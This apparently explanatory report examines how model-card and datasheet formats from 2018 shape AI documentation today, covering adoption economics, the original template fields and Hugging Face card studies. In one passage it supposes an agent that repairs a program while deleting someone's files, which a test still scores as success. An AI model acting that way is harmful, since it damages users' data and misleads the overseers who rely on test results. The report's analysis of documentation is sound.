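# Path dependence in AI documentation: model cards, system cards and what they leave out

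## Documentation formats and what path dependence means

AI developers publish documents that describe the data they collected, the models they trained and the tests they ran. Most of these documents follow a documentation format, a shared set of headings or questions that readers expect every such document to cover. Each heading or question, such as "intended use", is called a field. Researchers designed most of the formats in 2018 and 2019, when the usual subject was a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort photographs or comments into categories. Companies now use formats derived from these to document general-purpose models that write software and carry out long tasks on their own.

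Path dependence is a process in which early events shape later outcomes because adoption makes further adoption more attractive. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, drawing on typewriters and railways, and have argued about it ever since. For AI documentation, the question is how far the early designs still determine what a reader finds out.

Four kinds of document come up throughout this report. A datasheet describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a dataset's creators write one for its future users, reading all the questions before they collect any data and answering them as they work. A model card describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the developer release a one- to two-page record with the model, for readers ranging from software developers and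 policymakers to the people affected by the model's decisions. A system card is a longer document that a company usually publishes when it releases an AI system. It describes the safety tests, risks and safeguards for customers, outside researchers and regulators. An evaluation report covers only the tests. The developer's own testers or an outside organisation write it after running an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do), for readers who have to judge the result. It can appear before, at or after release.

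### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars have just arrived and no rule sets which side of the road to drive on. Drivers don't care which side they use. But once a few more of them happen to drive on the left, the left is the better choice for the next driver, and soon everybody drives there. Nobody could have predicted the side from the drivers' preferences, and the side that wins need not be the better one.

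His formal model adds differences in taste. Suppose two documentation formats, A and B, compete. Developers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must pick a format and keep it. Half are type R, who value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half are type S, who value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a format adds 1 to its value for later developers.

Suppose three type R developers arrive first and take A, which they prefer. When a type S developer arrives, A is worth 8 + 3 = 11 to her, while B, which nobody uses, is worth 10, so she picks A against her own taste. For the next two S developers, A is worth 12 and then 13, against 10 for B, so all six developers end up on A. If the same six arrive in the opposite order, with the three S developers first, they all end up on B, even though their tastes and the formats are the same.

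If *a* developers already use format A and *b* use format B, a type S developer abandons B when 8 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, meaning that A leads by more than 2. Type R developers abandon A when B leads by more than 2. A lead of exactly 2 leaves the opposing type indifferent, and the example assumes they stick with their taste. Until one format leads by more than 2, everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Once either format leads by 3, every newcomer picks it and its lead can only grow. This is lock-in, the state in which newcomers keep choosing the established option even if they would otherwise prefer another.

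With these numbers, lock-in takes nine arrivals on average. The first arrival raises the chance that its preferred format wins from one half to two thirds, and a second arrival of the same type raises it to five sixths. A format that most arrivals prefer can still lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical restatement, gives the formula for groups of unequal size. Under that formula, if 60 per cent of arrivals prefer A, B still takes the whole market about 23 per cent of the time.

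All of this depends on the bonus. If it is zero, each developer follows their own taste, and the market settles near an even split whatever the order of arrival. If it is negative, as when popularity raises the price of a scarce input, newcomers drift towards whichever option is behind. If it is positive, the timing of an intervention also matters. A small subsidy to B can bring an S developer back when A leads by 3, but when A leads by 50, the same developer gains 48 by choosing A, and a small subsidy won't change that choice.

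Neither format in this example is better overall, so lock-in does no obvious damage. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a table to show that it could. The first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's value rises faster as people join. Each newcomer compares the current values and chooses A, so nobody ever adopts B, although on one reading of the table B would have served everyone better once more than thirty had joined.

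### What the adopter bonus means for a document

The benefit of doing what others do is easy to see in road traffic but less obvious for documents. The closest argument for it comes from corporate law. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, asked why companies keep putting the same standard clauses into their charters and bond agreements. A clause that many firms have used is quick to draft and less likely to contain a mistake. Courts have already ruled on what it means, and investors know how to price it. If other firms keep using it, lawyers will stay familiar with it and new rulings will keep it up to date.

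Much of this applies to documentation formats. A developer who uses the familiar headings of a model card benefits because other developers use them too. Readers know where to look, the developer can use whatever software already exists for producing or collecting such cards, and readers can compare two models because both cards cover the same topics. Mitchell and colleagues counted on such comparisons from the start, writing that if model cards became standard, potential users could compare models in a well-informed way.

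The bonus probably shrinks, though, because readers learn little about the format from the ten-thousandth card that they hadn't learned by the thousandth. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market when their returns level off, so a rival format may have more room than it does in the simple model.

Some clauses are standard because they are good, but Kahan and Klausner saw several ways for a stock clause to serve firms badly. It may have been poor from the beginning, firms with different needs may all end up using it, or it may have suited its time and stayed standard after business changed. The last case is the closest parallel to AI documentation, because what is being documented has changed so much since 2018. Kahan and Klausner also offered an explanation that does not depend on any bonus. Clients judge a lawyer by how contracts turn out, and a stock clause is more predictable,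 so a cautious lawyer may prefer it even where a custom clause would serve the client better. An employee drafting a system card has a similar reason to reuse last year's headings.

### QWERTY and its critics

Path dependence became famous through the example of the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his machine so that the typebars would clash less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. QWERTY's position was weak for years. The United States is unlikely to have had more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and some competing machines had no typebars to jam. The rival "Ideal" layout had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s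 the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington keyboard from the start. A machine was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and a typist's skill was worth more if many offices owned the machine. As more people adopted the same layout, the cost of the whole system fell for each of them. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Documents are similar in that a developer can add a heading in an afternoon, but readers' habits and the software written around the old headings change slowly.

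After explaining why one keyboard won, David claimed that it was the wrong one. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days, and he concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence for that. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular account in *Reason*, goes through the Navy study in detail. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 typists given further training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they used the averages of the first four tests and the last four, which raised the starting speed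 and lowered the final one. The higher starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert in time-and-motion studies, and by one later account he ran the experiment himself.

The General Services Administration, a US government agency, commissioned a test in the 1950s that had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who trained further on QWERTY. The test was small, and it measured retraining, so it is weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn. It still discredits the claim of a ten-day payback, and with it the best-known example of a market stuck with a plainly worse standard.

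Laboratory experiments have not supplied a replacement. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran experimental markets in 2009 and never saw an inferior product persist. They placed the danger "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

The dispute is over how often the assumptions of Arthur's model hold in the real world, which David himself had called an open empirical question. None of this affects the model's arithmetic.

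### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the quarrel comes from using one term for several claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sorted them into degrees:

- In first-degree path dependence an early choice persists and does no harm. Someone who once parted his hair on the left may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People may regret it, yet they made no mistake given what they knew.
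- In third-degree path dependence people know, or could find out, that a feasible option is worth more than it costs to adopt, and still they do not get it.

Only third-degree path dependence is an error that someone could have corrected. Switching costs count, so keeping an old format that is slightly worse than a new one is not an error in this sense if replacing it would be expensive.

Listing the licence before the intended use in a model card is at most first-degree path dependence. The lack of a field in a 2018 template for how a model behaves when it acts on its own looks second-degree, since one of the two worked examples in the model card paper was a smile detector. That gap would become third-degree if developers today knew of a workable field whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks for everyone concerned, but still left it out.

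Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, and they use Arthur's table to explain why. If adopters know the table and expect many others to adopt, each will choose B. If nobody knows it, nobody could have corrected the choice. If only a few people know it, they can profit from it, because whoever owns B can pay early adopters to join and recover the cost from later ones.

That last argument is weaker for documentation. Nobody collects a fee when a developer uses the model card's headings, so nobody can expect to earn back the cost of launching a better set. Arthur built his model for technologies that, like these headings, are open to all. A regulator or a platform that many developers use might launch a better set in place of an owner, but either would need a motive other than collecting fees.

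### Three tests

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, complained that researchers use the term "path dependence" for almost anything that persists. They split the process into three phases: a period of fairly open choice, a period in which the choice reinforces itself, and a lock-in that binds even newcomers, despite more efficient alternatives. Each phase suggests a test of whether AI documentation is path dependent.

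One condition for path dependence is that the early choice was open. The designers of the first templates must have had real alternatives, because if any sensible person would have chosen the same fields, who wrote first doesn't explain the choice. An open choice need not be random. Sydow and colleagues point out that a path can start with a deliberate strategy as well as an accident, and that earlier events always influence the choice.

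Path dependence also requires that adoption of a format led to further adoption. The evidence must show that later developers copied earlier documents, or that readers, tools or rules made the established format more attractive because others already used it. Shared headings alone are not enough, since developers may have chosen them independently for the same reason.

The hardest test is whether a known better option failed to displace the old one. Somebody must have published a better option that was practical for developers to adopt, and newcomers must have passed it over even though they would have chosen it if most others had not been using the old one. Their preference is difficult to establish, because a company that leaves out an awkward test result may want to withhold it whatever the template, and from the outside that can look exactly like lock-in.

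## What the first templates asked for, and why

In 2018 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. It made almost no mistakes on light-skinned men, but its error rate reached 33 per cent on darker-skinned women, according to research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini had taken up the subject as a graduate student, after commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Gebru and colleagues cited the research in the first draft of their datasheet proposal in March 2018.

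A single accuracy figure can hide a failure of this size. Suppose a test set holds photographs of 900 light-skinned men and 100 darker-skinned women, and a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the men and 33 per cent of the women. It makes 9 mistakes on the men and 33 on the women, or 42 in 1,000, so the seller can truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 96 per cent.

Software that rated text had similar trouble. Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scores online comments by how toxic a reader is likely to find them. Some users noticed that its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Mitchell and colleagues thought teams like Jigsaw's might catch such biases earlier if model cards became a standard part of a launch.

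"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked developers to break results down by group, and then by combinations of groups. To explain why combinations matter, it cited a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the women hired as secretaries were White, and the Black people hired for the factories were men. A table with one row for women and another for Black people would likewise hide how a model performs for Black women.

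The precedents came from cars and medicines. Crash-test dummies became part of US safety standards in 1973, but almost all of them had a typical male build, and female dummies were not required in frontal tests until 2011. One study of cars built between 1998 and 2008, cited by Gebru and colleagues, found that women wearing seat belts were 47 per cent more likely than men to be seriously injured in similar crashes. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug companies to break down their safety and effectiveness data by sex, race and age. But as late as 2013, according to Gebru and colleagues, most federally funded clinical trials still did not report results by sex.

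### What each field was for

The idea of a standard document came from electronics, where even the cheapest resistor has a datasheet listing its operating limits and test results. Gebru and colleagues wrote that manufacturers publish datasheets partly because no engineer would buy a component without one, and partly because a seller who hasn't ruled out a dangerous use may have to pay if the part fails and hurts someone. They acknowledged that liability would be a weaker incentive in AI, where it is hard to trace a failure back to a dataset, and that fewer people might adopt datasheets as a result.

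Their draft sorted its questions into seven groups, most of which follow a dataset through its life:

- Motivation covers why somebody made the dataset, who paid for it and what else it could be used for.
- Composition covers what the examples are, how many there are and which groups of people appear in them.
- Collection covers who gathered the data, what they were paid and whether the sample represents the wider population.
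- Preprocessing covers what the creators cleaned or removed, and whether they kept the raw version.
- Distribution covers licences, fees and restrictions on access.
- Maintenance covers who hosts the dataset and how users will hear about errors.
- Legal and ethical considerations cover whether the people in the data knew about it and consented, and whether it could harm them.

The questions were meant to make creators think of things they would otherwise have missed, and to give readers answers that would help them decide whether the data suited a task. Gebru and colleagues tried them on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews. They could not find answers to some questions and marked those gaps in red. A later revision put questions about uses in their own group, dropped the separate legal and ethical group, and moved questions about consent and harm to the stages where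 they arise.

The draft also mentioned datasheets for pretrained models but left the questions for those to future work. Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, took up that work and settled on a template with nine sections.

*Model details* gives the developer, date, version, type and licence, so that readers can match a known bug to the right version or spot a conflict of interest. *Intended use* describes the uses and users the developer had in mind. It also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea that came from warning labels on food and toys. The card for a language classifier might list very short texts as out of scope.

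*Factors* lists whatever might change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting. The developer should list the relevant factors and the tested factors separately, and explain any difference between the two lists. *Metrics* names the measures of error and the reasons for choosing them. The choice can depend on whose interests the developer considers. The operator of a surveillance system worries about missed matches, while the people under surveillance worry about false ones, so Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting both.

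*Evaluation data* lists the test sets, which should include public ones that outsiders can use and some cases harder than the model's normal work. *Training data* should give the same detail where possible. *Quantitative analyses* reports the results for each factor and for combinations of factors. *Ethical considerations* covers sensitive data, effects on human life, possible harms and what the developer did to reduce them. *Caveats and recommendations* covers anything the other sections leave out, such as a group missing from the test data.

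Five of the nine sections, from factors to quantitative analyses, mostly help a reader find out how well the model works and for whom, which was the right emphasis for face and toxicity classifiers.

### The rival proposals of 2018

Path dependence requires that the early choice was open, and in 2018 it was, because there was no established standard. In a survey reported in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), 74 per cent of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. At least three other groups published their own formats that year, and they differed on basic matters.

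Holland and colleagues based their dataset label on the Nutrition Facts panel that Congress required on many American foods in 1990. A computer can calculate much of the label, whereas a person has to write a datasheet. The label has seven modules. Only the one for basic facts, such as file size, licence and percentage of missing cells, is compulsory, and the dataset's publisher picks whichever others fit. Some modules are written descriptions of the data's origin and of each column. Others show simple statistics, charts of how two columns vary together, or a comparison with an outside source such as the census. A company could use some modules to describe data it was unwilling to release. The prototype was limited to tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

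In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman proposed a document for collections of text and speech. They worried that technology built with data from one population would be used on another. A data statement therefore describes, in prose, the people behind the language, so that a developer can notice the mismatch before release. Holland and colleagues reported that Bender and Friedman wanted such statements to be required in the field's academic publications.

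IBM's template differed most from the model card. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) based *FactSheets* on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer describes a product's history and the tests it has passed. Many industries use these declarations even where the law doesn't require them. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may contain several models, as the customer buys it. It has to cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.

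These proposals could be used together. Mitchell and colleagues suggested attaching any of the others to a model card to describe the data, and they noted a resemblance to TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline. Still, a developer with time for only one document had to choose, and the choice affected what readers would learn. Security and provenance were main topics in a FactSheet, but the model card has no section for either. A document about a service also has an obvious place to describe the filters and tools around a model, which a document about the model alone can leave out.

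The choice of format probably made little difference on other points. All of these formats described what readers were getting and where it came from. In 2018 people had little reason to ask how a system behaves when it works unsupervised for hours, so the documentation would probably have left that out whichever proposal had become the standard.

### Limits that the model card's designers accepted

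Some of what model cards leave out today was optional from the start. In their summary of the nine sections, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". If the data was proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, they asked only for basic details, such as how the examples are spread across groups. They made no such general exception for test data. They also wrote that the model details section should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques.

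"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses the first of these exceptions, for proprietary data, in its second worked example, a card for Perspective API's toxicity classifier. The card's entry for training data begins with the word "proprietary". It then describes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which crowdworkers had labelled as toxic or not, but nobody could check this description.

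The model card's length, one or two pages, was also a choice. Datasheets for datasets were meant to run three to five pages. The electronics industry had no such rule. Among the examples Gebru and colleagues listed, the datasheet for a resistor took 2 pages and the one for a family of microcontrollers took 56. A short card is easier to write and more likely to be read, but a developer with a complicated product has to leave out most of the details.

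Mitchell and colleagues presented their list of sections as an incomplete starting point that developers could adapt, and they warned that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the person writing it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore wanted other checks alongside it, including outside audits and testing by people who try to make the model fail.

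A model card was meant to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the benefits of releasing it outweighed the risks. It was designed to help users handle the released model, not to show how the reviewers had reached their judgement, which is much of what outsiders now want to know about the most capable models.

### One card for a smile detector, another for an agent

The paper's first worked example is a card for a program that classifies faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling. The table compares the card's main entries with those a developer might write today for an imaginary general-purpose agent that takes written instructions, browses the web, and writes and runs code for hours at a time.

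| Field | Smile detector (2018) | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Google and University of Toronto, version 1; a neural network trained to recognise faces, then smiles | Developer, date and version; its tools and permissions matter as much as the type of network |
| Intended use | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions | "Work done on a computer" |
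| Factors | Tested: sex and age. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting | Users' language and background, and also the tools, the permissions and the length of the task |
| Metrics | Four error rates, at a decision threshold of 0.5 | Share of tasks completed; no threshold |
| Evaluation data | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs | Jobs in simulated workplaces, with many acceptable ways to finish |
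| Training data | Training portion of CelebA | Text from much of the web, practice tasks, perhaps other models' outputs |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for younger and older men and women | An overall score for each test |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures; the card infers nothing new about them | Anything from privacy to help with weapons |
| Caveats | No labels for skin type; only two sexes | Whatever the developer thinks worth adding |

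The card works well for the smile detector. When the program labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more of the real smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues could therefore advise that the detector suits an app that picks out fun moments, where finding a smile matters more than being sure that nobody is smiling. They could also suggest that further training on pictures of older men might even out the errors.

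The card also shows what was not tested. CelebA had no labels for skin type, so the paper's example card could not include results on the problem that had prompted the work. Because the card lists relevant factors separately from tested ones, readers are unlikely to mistake the missing results for good ones.

The same card lists only CelebA as training data, although the developers had trained the network to recognise faces before they trained it on smiles. It gives no data source for the face-recognition stage, and none of its headings makes the omission visible. A reader in 2018 may not have cared, but today a model often gets most of its abilities from its earlier training.

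The "intended use" section is the first part of the model card template that works poorly for an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define uses as broadly as they liked, but a buyer learns little from a definition that covers almost any use. A list of what the agent may do without asking permission would be more useful, but the template has no prompt for one.

The term "decision threshold" makes no sense for an agent. The smile detector produces a number for each photograph and answers "smiling" if the number is above 0.5. An agent asked to repair a program produces an afternoon's work instead of a single number. It may fix the fault but delete somebody's files on the way, and a test that only checks whether the program runs will count this as a success. Error rates are also hard to apply, because a false positive is a "yes" where the right answer was "no", and most of an agent's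 tasks are not yes-or-no questions.

Breaking down the results also becomes impractical. Two sexes and two age groups make four combinations, which fit on a small chart. If an agent works in 30 languages on 20 kinds of task with 5 sets of tools, there are 3,000 combinations, and the template gives developers no guidance on which few to report. The original reason for the breakdown still applies, since an agent may well serve some groups worse than others.

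Mitchell and colleagues said their framework could document any trained model, and they considered some that were not classifiers. For translation or speech recognition, they suggested calculating a score for each group of people and comparing the scores. This extends the method to many other kinds of model when readers need to know how good an output is, but it helps less when they need to know what the system did to produce it.

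A candid developer could put all of this under "ethical considerations", which covers risks, their likelihood and how the developer reduced them. Most of what matters about the agent would then be in free text, and two developers could fill in the section so differently that nobody could compare their answers.

Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) proposed rebuilding that section in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*. They would keep its existing prompts under the name "risk environment and risk management" and add a "trustworthiness" section, with headings such as safety, security and reliability taken from European, OECD and US government guidelines. These headings would make it harder to forget a topic, but they name qualities that any system might have, so a developer documenting an agent would still have to work out what "reliable" means for an agent.

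### What the format still does well

Companies still build many classifiers, often to screen what people upload or what chatbots write, and group bias is still a problem. In guidance for developers who use its moderation classifier, OpenAI describes training it on fill-in sentences such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hate if the blank held the name of a real group, and as harmless if it held an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier version's average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The tests in the toxicity card had used the same kind of sentence.

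People working on child safety were slow to take up model cards. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in April that platforms were relying on classifiers to find new images of child sexual abuse, though the classifiers' makers published almost nothing about how well they worked. Fewer than five such classifiers were on sale, so buyers had little power to demand information. Possessing the images is illegal in most places, which makes testing difficult, and no company wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures without a competitor's for comparison. Some people also feared that publishing a classifier's weak points would help offenders evade it. François and colleagues replied that offenders find weak points anyway, and that a platform that knows about them can send the doubtful images to human reviewers.

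In November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of this kind. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first ever. The post is by ROOST, a group that makes free safety software and had connected the classifier to its own review tool, Coop. Many of the card's headings would have been familiar in 2019, including data, intended uses, demographic performance and known limitations. Others are new, such as a section on how to fit the classifier into a larger child-safety system.

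The section on demographic performance reports the kind of result that model cards were invented to bring out. The classifier's main signal caught 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no cards. The paper's praise comes partly from the format's inventor, Mitchell, who co-wrote it, but the numbers are useful regardless. How far they apply to real cases depends on whether the test images resemble what platforms receive, and US racial categories are a poor guide to how a child looks in a photograph.

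OpenAI also reported weaker results on images of the youngest children and said that it had not tested video. It warned that precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, can differ greatly between testing and use. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of abuse images and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 900 correctly and 10 wrongly, for a precision of 99 per cent. On a platform where one image in 10,000 shows abuse, a million uploads include 100 such images. The classifier catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless images, so precision falls below 1 per cent, and a platform that had planned its staffing around the test result would have far too few reviewers.

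Mitchell and colleagues had this kind of practical help in mind, and it depends on somebody filling in the card. ROOST has tried to encourage that by designing Coop to show a model card by default for every outside classifier it connects to, even if some fields are empty.

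## How a hosting platform's template spread the model card

Hugging Face made much the same choice as ROOST, years earlier and on a far larger scale. The company runs a website where anyone can upload a trained model for others to download, and every model's page has a space labelled "Model Card". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) credits the site with making the format popular among practitioners. But the name could spread without the contents, because a developer can publish a model card that leaves out most of the fields.

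### A README with a new label

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a shared folder for the model's files. Software developers have long put a text file called README in such folders to explain what is inside, and the site displays this file as the model card. The file opens with a metadata header, a few lines in a fixed layout that software can read, and the rest is free text. The header records facts such as whether the model was adapted from another.

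Hugging Face suggests a template for the card's free text. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists its usual sections as training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to start. Neither environmental impact nor how to start had its own section among the original nine. The list omits the original section on factors, where developers were supposed to state which groups and conditions they had compared. The company also offers a guidebook and the Model Cards Writing Tool, a web form for people who would rather not format text by hand. AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two programs that train models for their users, write part of the card automatically.

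Hugging Face does not check what a README contains before it publishes a model. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined whether documents labelled as model cards contained more of the information that the original proposal asked for. It checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on that proposal: 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 model cards on GitHub (a general site for sharing code), 28 from companies, and 30 ordinary GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards. On average, the Hugging Face cards held about as much of the requested information as the ordinary READMEs. Only one of the Hugging Face cards discussed ethics or bias, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 on behalf of the models' creators.

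Companies did better, and so did developers on GitHub who had adopted the format without being prompted. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, so their fuller cards are weak evidence that the format makes people write more. The test was also strict, because the raters mostly ignored linked material and 44 per cent of the Hugging Face cards did little more than point to a research paper.

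### What the cards contained in 2022

Liang and colleagues counted all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of 1 October 2022. These came from 20,455 accounts, and the number of repositories was doubling every 22 weeks. Of the repositories, 32,111 (42.8 per cent) had a card. A caption in the paper gives this percentage, but the main text gives 44.2 per cent, which doesn't match the counts. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads.

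Liang and colleagues wrote a program that searched the cards' headings and text for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. The table gives the share of cards in which the program found each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
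| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained the model, but few wrote about how well it worked or where it failed. Adjusted for model type, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by nearly 0.3.

The environmental impact section was filled in on 639 cards, or 2.0 per cent, and in 542 of them the text matched what AutoNLP or AutoTrain produces. Without those, 97 cards remain, or 0.3 per cent. This section can be filled in automatically because the software that trains the model can also estimate its emissions, with no extra work for the developer. A model's limitations are harder to fill in automatically because somebody first has to find out what they are.

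Even the completed sections often lacked the information Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Evaluation sections tended to report one score for a whole test set, which can hide a failure on a small group. Only 8.1 per cent of the sections on uses mentioned uses to avoid. Among the 100 most popular models, 89.2 per cent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was for demonstration only. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it what goes wrong or how often.

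### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a good card attracts users. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. The first 26 went online in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

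As controls, the researchers randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left them unchanged. They divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the results, and compared the three weeks before the cards were added with the three weeks after. The estimated effect of a card is the change among the models that received one, minus the change among the controls.

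In the batch of 16, downloads rose by an average of 29.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the controls showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for the controls, so the cards had no visible effect.

The paper suggests that Thanksgiving masked the effect in the larger batch. This is unconvincing because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should have held back the controls too.

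The experiment is still better evidence than the download totals, since popular models may simply have more diligent makers. But the effect comes from only 16 models over three weeks, so at most it supports the claim that a detailed card sometimes brings in users. It also has little bearing on path dependence. If cards attract downloads, a developer gains by writing one even when nobody else does, whereas the bonus in Arthur's model grows as others adopt the same format.

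### Popular models in 2025 and 2026

By January 2026 nearly every popular model had a card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found cards for 498. Of the 500 models, 376 (75.2 per cent) had safety-specific fields, but only 106 (21.2 per cent) had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model.

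The safety figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues appear to have counted any card that used at least one word from a long list, including ordinary ones such as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". "Capabilities" alone puts a card in their two most common categories, information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A card that mentions a model's coding capabilities could therefore be counted as having safety information.

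The figure for use policies, on the other hand, would almost double to about 40 per cent if it included Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because the models' cards don't mention it.

Among these 500 models, downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of safety-related words on a card. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many such words, while Qwen's contained few. The weak link with downloads is compatible with the 2022 finding that the top 100 models had fuller cards than average, because that average included tens of thousands of obscure models. But if users were choosing between popular models by how frankly the cards covered safety, the download figures should have shown some sign of it.

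In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. The long documents for the five leading models may account for many of the 947, but the variety is still hard to reconcile with lock-in to a fixed set of fields. Developers share the name "model card" and a rough idea of what belongs in one, but readers who want to compare two models still have to search for the matching passages, so they get little of the expected benefit of a common format.

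The technical topics were again the best documented. More than 90 per cent of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent included some information on safety evaluation, often without detail.

Mamirov and colleagues separately scored the public documentation of 50 models. A program searched the web for each topic, and three language models rated the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent, with the majority rating counting. The documentation lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucination (making things up) and 116 on tests of child safety. Each of these topics was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50, so developers missed 74 per cent of the available points on deception. The ranking depends partly on the weights, though, because refusals were worth only 1 point per model and could never have lost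 more than 50.

The studies that found limitations in 17.4 per cent of cards in 2022 and safety fields in 75.2 per cent in 2026 measured different things in different samples, so the higher figure is not evidence of progress.

| Study | Hugging Face cards examined | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 50, from models with over 5,000 downloads a month | A person's yes or no to each of 22 questions |
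| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 on the site in October 2022 | Keywords for each section of the template |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100, from varied kinds of model | Whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent |
| Chae and colleagues | Those of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 | Any word from a list of safety terms |

Most of the cards counted in 2022 were for models that few people used, and a sample of the most-downloaded models leaves out such models. To learn whether cards have improved, somebody would have to run the 2022 program again on today's cards.

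### Why fields stay empty

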